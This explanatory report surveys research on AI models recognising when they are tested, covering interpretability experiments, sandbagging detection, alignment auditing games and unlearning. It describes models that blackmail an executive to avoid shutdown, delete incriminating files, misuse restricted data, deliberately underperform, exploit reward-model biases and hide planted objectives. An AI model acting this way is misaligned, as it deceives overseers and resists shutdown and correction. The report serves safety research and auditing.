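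Recognised tests also reduce the usable sample. If a model behaves well in 100 tests that it mistakes for real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If it instead recognises 80 of the 100 tests, only the other 20 count, and the limit rises to about 14 per cent.

Most recent models can recognise tests. When *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use, all had an AUROC above 0.75 across 13 benchmarks. An earlier benchmark that it cites found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 when the model was working as an agent. Models' statements about tests give only a lower bound on this ability. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1 per cent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of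 it.

Models' ability to recognise tests has already affected what developers and evaluators are willing to conclude. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of misalignment tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research independently tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained its low rates of deception. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests can largely be distinguished from real use using its internal representations. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

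### Why realistic tests are only a partial remedy

Making tests look more like real use helps, but testers can remove only the clues they notice. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote harmful requests in two versions, one with a plausible web address and one with an obviously fake one. The fake version was more often identified as a possible test, but the plausible version accounted for 43 per cent of the cases in which the model QwQ-32B identified one.

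The situations that matter most are also the hardest to imitate. Testers can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so they have to invent a company, its emails and files, and a coincidence that makes misconduct tempting. After making a scenario more realistic, they still need to find out whether the model recognised it as a test, because a model may do so without saying so.

Reading activations could help to answer that question, but Anthropic doesn't see it as a substitute for realistic tests. It thinks even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

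### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a 2025 experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers tried to find out how the model would act if it were less suspicious that it was being tested. To do this, they collected 14 directions in its activations that might represent being in a test.

Ten of the directions were features from a sparse autoencoder. During training, four of these had become more active on misalignment tests, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six, including one labelled "living in a simulation or dream", less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. The last four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of them, the researchers took the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its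 activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

They then steered the model away from each direction separately, at every token. They set the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that kept the text coherent.

The main test used the 100 scenarios in which the unsteered model had never misbehaved but had usually said it suspected a test. Each scenario gave the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. Anthropic found that suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For some directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero. For most of the others, it rose to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 or 9 per cent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11 per cent of the time without steering.

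As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random autoencoder features of the same length. This reduced talk of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so the result probably wasn't due to the strength of the steering alone. The control matches the ten chosen features better than it matches the four contrast directions, because the researchers did not standardise the lengths of those directions.

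In one scenario, the model's files show that it has been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. The unaltered model didn't mention a test and refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed a direction representing being in a test rather than a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. It wrote nothing about whether this was right, which is unusual for misaligned actions in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that suppressing the direction may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering their ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

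The effect varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, where the model had mentioned being tested only 10 per cent of the time, suppression never led to misconduct. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted more strongly, and with some directions suppressed it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training probably came from recognising tests and that some of it was genuine. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues separately for genuine improvement on the grounds that the model also behaved better in parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to tell a test from real use.

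The researchers also suppressed the directions in 50 longer conversations, in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to improve a content filter and had access to real users' data marked "do not use". The unaltered model left the data out. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, the model used the data even though it wrote that this violated the policy. In most of the additional misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions or temptations, and it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

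These experiments show what happens when researchers reduce a feature's activity, but not how much its natural variation matters. To estimate that, Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from the earlier version without steering it. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. Those features therefore account for a small part of the model's good behaviour in these scenarios.

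### Test awareness in open models

Outside Anthropic, the results are less consistent. Abdelnabi and Salem studied three open models that write out their reasoning. They used a language model to find passages of reasoning that raised the possibility of a test, then trained a probe that distinguished the activations on these passages from those on ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They then edited each model's weights instead of its activations, adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the 800 rows of feed-forward weights most closely aligned with it.

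The edits changed how often the models suspected a test. For QwQ-32B on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the rate was 22.9 per cent before editing. Editing in one direction reduced it to zero, and editing in the other raised it to 54.7 per cent. The edits didn't significantly change how often the models carried out these requests, at least as judged by a language model. The researchers therefore used a simpler test, in which a model could forge a document, such as a university transcript, by calling a software tool. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model carried out for real universities and for invented ones such as "Test University".

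| Model | University | Unaltered | Less aware of tests | More aware of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8 | 5.4 points lower | 40.2 |

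Like Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 did more harm when it was less aware of tests, but the other two models did less. Suspecting a test seems to make those two more likely to comply, perhaps because nothing real is at stake, so ordinary tests could make them look more dangerous than they are. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

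The numbers are harder to interpret than Anthropic's because they compare the edited model with the unedited model, not with models edited along random directions. Editing Qwen3 either way along the direction increased compliance, though only slightly in one case, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model. The direction may also represent more than awareness of being tested. In many of the passages used to train the probe, the model writes that the user may be checking whether it will refuse. Removing that idea could also remove a reminder to refuse.

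In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried a simpler method from Hua and colleagues (2025) on six open models. The method uses 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user, and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the resulting difference-of-means direction separated real conversations from questions in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, it did worse than chance.

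The probe was little use for predicting which responses would mention a test. Its correlation with stated awareness stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in most of them random directions predicted it equally well. The low correlation was partly unavoidable, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. But when Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the evaluation side of the direction, stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Stronger steering at some layers made one model return empty responses. If steering along a direction changes what a model says about tests, that is therefore not good evidence that the direction measures when the model recognises one.

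### How the Jacobian lens works

In all these studies the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for, or sort through features with approximate labels. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead turns an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method:

1. Run the model on 1,000 varied texts and choose a layer.
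2. At each position in each text, calculate how a tiny change in that layer's activation would change the final-layer activation, both at the same position and at every later one. The resulting grid of derivatives is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over all texts and positions to get one matrix, J, for the layer.
4. Multiply a new activation h from that layer by J, then apply the model's own final steps, which are normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax.
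5. Sort the vocabulary by the resulting scores and read the words at the top.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

An activation's effect on the output depends partly on the particular text. Averaging across many texts removes most of this dependence and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Later positions matter because a model may compute something many words before using it.

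The simpler logit lens skips J and applies W_U directly to h, as if every layer represented concepts in the same way. An example with two-number activations shows the difference. Suppose h is (1, 2), and in the final layer the first number favours the word "test" and the second favours "bread". The logit lens gives "test" a score of 1 and "bread" a score of 2, so "bread" comes first, with a probability of 73 per cent. But suppose that the layers in between swap the two numbers. Then J is the matrix that swaps them, Jh is (2, 1), and "test" comes first with 73 per cent. (The example leaves out normalisation.)

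Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a readout for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the model's layers, "spider" appears near the top of the readout's list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so in this case the word corresponded to something the model was using.

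Once J exists, a readout takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, but it can list only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" therefore appears as two separate words, and a concept with no one-word name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how the words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

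The lens also misses most of what a model computes. The part of the activations it captures accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that well-practised skills, such as continuing a text in the right language, don't depend on this part. A bad habit that training had made automatic might not depend on it either. If the lens shows no worrying words, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no harmful plans.

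### Removing signs of a test from a blackmail scenario

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to switch it off later that day. As the model read about the affair, before it had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal". When the model read about the shutdown, the lens listed "threat" and "survival". Near the beginning of the prompt, it also listed "fake" and "fictional".

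To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected words such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock" that had ranked high in the readouts. They removed, at every token, the corresponding directions from the activations in the middle layers. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unaltered | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
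| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the large majority of altered runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But a 7 per cent rate of blackmail is serious, and the original test didn't reveal it.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher invited by Anthropic finds it fairly persuasive that words about blackmail and fakery appear in the readouts, but is more hesitant about the effect of removing them. The lens finds directions that make the model say particular words, so removing those directions may only stop it from writing "fake" or "test". Whether the model has written that it is in a test can then change what it does next. The reviewer still expects a real effect in the same direction, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail,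 even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

The result also calls for caution for two other reasons. The researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, and not with models altered along random directions, a comparison that made the earlier Sonnet 4.5 experiment more convincing. They also chose the words from readouts on the same six prompts they used for the test, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other scenarios.

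### Measuring awareness with the lens

The lens can also measure awareness without altering the model. Anthropic's researchers scored it by taking the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". On transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the score agreed fairly well (AUROC 0.853) with natural language autoencoders, which had flagged unspoken awareness at 0.2 per cent of the positions examined.

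The researchers used the score to check whether realistic tests work. They compared 11 sets of tests with versions that posed the same task without the obvious signs of artificiality. The score fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. The rewriting reduced the signs of awareness but didn't remove them, which supports the view that realism is worth pursuing but doesn't solve the problem.

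The score doesn't separate tests from real use cleanly. Of 16 sets of tests, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than real conversations. The score is a rough measure because it relies on two words, and "fictional" might score highly whenever someone discusses a novel. Agreement with the autoencoders is also weaker support than it looks, because nobody knows how often the autoencoders are right. The reviewer suspects that both methods depend on the model's vocabulary in similar ways. If the lens showed awareness during a test and the model didn't mention it, the reviewer would be moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test.

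### Two models with known faults

The researchers tested whether the lens can detect misaligned tendencies as well as suspicion, using two model organisms, which are models that colleagues had deliberately trained to have a fault. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and this had spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. It first studied invented documents that described ways to cheat, then practised on real programming tasks with rewards, and finally received safety training, which left some of the misalignment in place.

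The researchers gave 40 ordinary programming requests, such as one for a function that validates credit card numbers, to versions of the model from each stage. They made each response begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. The lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for all three versions, but almost never did so for a normal model.

Anthropic presents this as the lens revealing a malicious goal. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that the words already appeared after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating for rewards. They may then have reflected the model's recent reading as much as its future behaviour. The words became more frequent after the second stage and less frequent after safety training, which suggests that they also track something about the model's behaviour.

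The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded it, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide this from users. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It didn't list either word for a normal model, and the logit lens didn't find them in the second model.

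The reviewer was unimpressed by the first result, because this kind of broad misalignment probably has a prominent direction that many methods would find. The second was more impressive, because researchers had previously needed a lot of work to discover that model's objective. But training a model to have a narrow fault may keep the subject constantly active in its representations, as happened with the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep a secret word. A fault that developed in ordinary training might be much less noticeable.

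*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens reads something like a working memory for intermediate results. It considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects many false positives. The reviewer and two junior colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Several worked, though sometimes weakly, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was less capable. Their version of the lens needed only 25 short texts, so other groups can easily test it further.

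### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test could also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, to hide what it is able to do. If it sandbagged on a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, the low score could lead the developer to release it with too few safeguards. Sandbagging requires recognising the test, and current models may well do so, because one of the highest awareness scores on the Jacobian lens came from BrowseComp, which measures skill at finding information online.

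Careless sandbagging is easy to detect. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. A model that gets only 10 right is almost certainly avoiding many correct answers it could have given. But a model that sandbags carefully would get about 25 right, or make the same mistakes as a weaker model, and its wrong answers would look like real mistakes.

Researchers have looked inside models for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. This normally lowers a model's score, but it sometimes raised the scores of models that were sandbagging, apparently because the noise disrupted the underperformance more than the ability itself. The method requires access to the weights but no examples of sandbagging.

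In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute used a game between two teams to test a range of methods for detecting sandbagging. The red team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and the blue team tried to tell them apart from normal models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used only outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Probes were more promising, but behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could make their results misleading. Further training was the most dependable way to recover the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. This sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

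That may be acceptable for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because the safeguards need to match the higher score whether the model was hiding an ability or had never been properly prompted to use it.

### Does an altered model show how the original would act?

Evidence from altered models is stronger for abilities than for misconduct. Adding noise or steering is very unlikely to give a model the answers to hard questions, so a model whose score then rises well above chance already had the ability. But the alteration itself might cause misconduct. When Sonnet 4.5 attempts blackmail after researchers remove some of its directions, suspicion of a test may have restrained the original model, or the researchers may have removed something else that restrained it.

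Anthropic acknowledges that a direction that seems to represent being in a test might also represent ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would make the model less ethical in any situation. The company considers this unlikely, because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same direction in situations that the model already treats as real. If misconduct rises just as much there, the direction represents more than being in a test.

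Other explanations call for other comparisons:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|
| Any push of this size disturbs the model | Random directions of the same length, and ordinary tasks to check that the model still works normally |
| The model can no longer write words such as "test" | Block those words in the output and leave the activations alone |
| The direction represents fiction in general | Suppress it while the model discusses novels or plays a character, and see what else changes |
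| The model still recognises the test in some other way | Measure awareness with a second method that had no part in choosing the direction |

The altered model may look safer than the original would be in real use if the last explanation is right, or more dangerous if any of the first three is. So the 7 per cent rate of blackmail is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it believed the scenario was real. For the same reason, a model that behaves well after researchers suppress one direction hasn't passed a realistic test.

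A more direct check would use a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. Researchers could train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, then suppress its awareness during a test and see whether its non-test behaviour appears at the expected rate. They would need several such models, trained in different ways, because a trained difference may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself. For models already in use, a developer could compare the altered model's behaviour with records of real conversations. This would work for common faults such as flattery, but real cases of blackmail would hopefully be too rare for a comparison.

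## Auditing a model for hidden traits before release

An *alignment audit* is an open-ended search for faults that a model may have but nobody has thought to test for, such as loyalty to a particular government or a habit of arguing against AI regulation. It differs from tests for known faults such as blackmail or sandbagging. The auditors, who may be people or AI agents, examine the model for a limited time and report what they find.

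Audits are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a new model's faults to check the results against. Researchers therefore score auditors on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. In an *auditing game*, one team trains such a model, auditors who haven't been told the fault search for it, and the first team compares their report with the fault it planted.

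### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to score highly with reward models, which automatically grade a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model, describe how it acquired the objective. It was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. It also acted on biases outside those 47, so it had learned the general objective as well as the individual habits.

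Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or its training. Three could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the game didn't separate the effects of the two. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers set an AI agent the same challenge. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own training data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry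 that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

In one run, the agent did combine interpretability with conversation. It hypothesized from a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

One model organism can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained half of the models on conversations that displayed the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. Before this step,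 the models trained on documents confessed in response to about half of the prompts designed to draw out a confession.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with chat alone. The best tools used only text. In the most successful one, a second language model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent, and two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession.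 They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

Some gains were much larger than these averages. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour by chatting, but it succeeded 88 per cent of the time when it had an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On another version, a sparse autoencoder listed features for AI governance and regulation even on generic prompts, and the agent then asked about the subject. An open-ended search needs this kind of hint because the auditor may otherwise never raise the topic on which the model misbehaves.

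Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to benefit from useful evidence. It would use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting, or follow a false lead, or observe the planted behaviour without recognising its importance. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. But AuditBench is easier than a real audit, because the agent knows there is a fault to find and is not penalised for nine wrong guesses.

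### How natural language autoencoders work

Part of the agent's difficulty was that a list of features or words still needs interpreting. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describe an activation in sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

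loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. The reconstructor has no access to the original activation, so the verbaliser can reduce the error only by putting information about the activation into the text.

The verbaliser receives a prompt with a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces that token's embedding with h multiplied by a constant, so the verbaliser processes the activation as though it were a word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It processes the verbaliser's description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into the estimate of h.

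Two plain copies of the model can't do this, because the verbaliser has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start by training them on summaries. They cut pieces of text off at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarises each piece, with instructions to describe what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

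Joint training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbaliser write a description of each.
3. Adjust the reconstructor so that its estimates move closer to the original activations.
4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors.

The verbaliser has to be trained with rewards because it outputs separate word choices, and backpropagation doesn't work across them. An added penalty for drift in its writing helps keep the descriptions readable.

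To measure progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share of error removed is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

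A high share shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the two models could in principle pass that information in a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbaliser could also raise the share by copying the text the model had been reading. It does copy some of it, but an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, too few to repeat a long document.

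The warm start creates a subtler problem because Opus 4.5 writes its summaries without access to the activations. The verbaliser therefore begins by imitating one model's guesses about another's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Joint training should remove claims that make the reconstruction worse, but it should do little to remove claims that merely sound plausible and don't affect the reconstruction error.

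### False details and edited explanations

The explanations contain false statements, and joint training doesn't make them noticeably rarer. For a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims usually still had some connection with the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Researchers at Anthropic therefore read the explanations for repeated themes. The evidence for this practice comes from claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. It is uncertain whether the practice works equally well for claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

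Steering provides a more direct test of those claims. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then had the reconstructor process both versions. Subtracting one result from the other gives a steering vector:

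Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They added this vector to the model's activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings, but some of the lines made little sense.

This could mean only that the vector makes the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model is planning. A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steering with the difference made the model much more likely to answer with an odd number. Random vectors had less effect. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the explanation had probably captured something that influenced the choice. However,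 the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The researchers had no direct way to check whether a model believes it is being tested, so they checked whether the explanations changed when that belief should change. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model grade the explanation for each token. They counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if at least one explanation referred to a test.

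Of 50 real coding sessions, 2 counted as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of responses that counted as aware exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 sets that the researchers rewrote.

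The rates are useful for comparing one set of tests with another, but their absolute size means little. A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would count nearly 5 per cent of responses as aware by mistake. The method also misses cases. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely included the relevant passage. Even the explanations of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test.

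### Russian replies to English prompts

The autoencoders were most useful when a model's behaviour made no sense. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user whose message mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka probably wasn't the cause, because the autoencoders' explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

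They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from very weak clues that the user was really a speaker of that language.

The explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that faulty training examples had taught the model to look for such clues. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model could predict the answer's language only by guessing the prompt's original language. They searched the training data and found examples of exactly this kind.

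### The hidden objective again

The researchers also returned to the model from the four-team game. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded if it established in its report that the model had learned that its habits exploited biases in reward models. In different runs, the agent could use different combinations of conversation, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and searches of the training data.

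Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the cause without access to any training data. Anthropic had not seen agents do this reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the unwanted chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the response. The explanations described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The tool also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage, because they found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

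This improves on the original game, where success depended on the training data. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on generic text, but they started it from a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. An auditor could do the same with a real model.

The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not the general concept. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several autoencoders. For Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model by current standards, joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The trained autoencoder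 writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to run on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Reading individual neurons

A neuron study that Anthropic published in November 2026 tried a much cheaper source of evidence. Researchers had largely given up on individual neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Every neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector:

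contribution to the stream = a × w

where a is how active the neuron is and w is the vector. A neuron is therefore like a small steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. The researchers read the vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

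*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety. The researchers chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words they promoted, without labelled examples or further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. A developer with good labels is therefore usually still better off training a probe, but neurons suit an auditor who doesn't yet know what to label.

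The audit used 68 small modifications to existing models. Of these, 58 gave the model a hidden behaviour and 10 were harmless, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
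| Outputs, and steering along the directions that the modification had changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times, while an auditor with only the text would have had to mention 2027 by chance.

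The neurons added 14 percentage points to what steering had achieved. Both tools also relied on comparing the modified model with the original, which showed the auditor where to look. The ranking differs from AuditBench's, where text-based tools did best, but the two studies used different models, auditors and text tools. The neuron study's text-only auditor didn't have AuditBench's strongest method.

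### Knowledge that training hides

The same researchers examined *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually test it with multiple-choice questions. A model that used to answer well appears to have forgotten the material if it now scores about 25 per cent on questions with four options, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

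Researchers tested 23 models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity, using 1,987 questions. They first asked for a letter from A to D, as is usual. Then they removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This second test requires only the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

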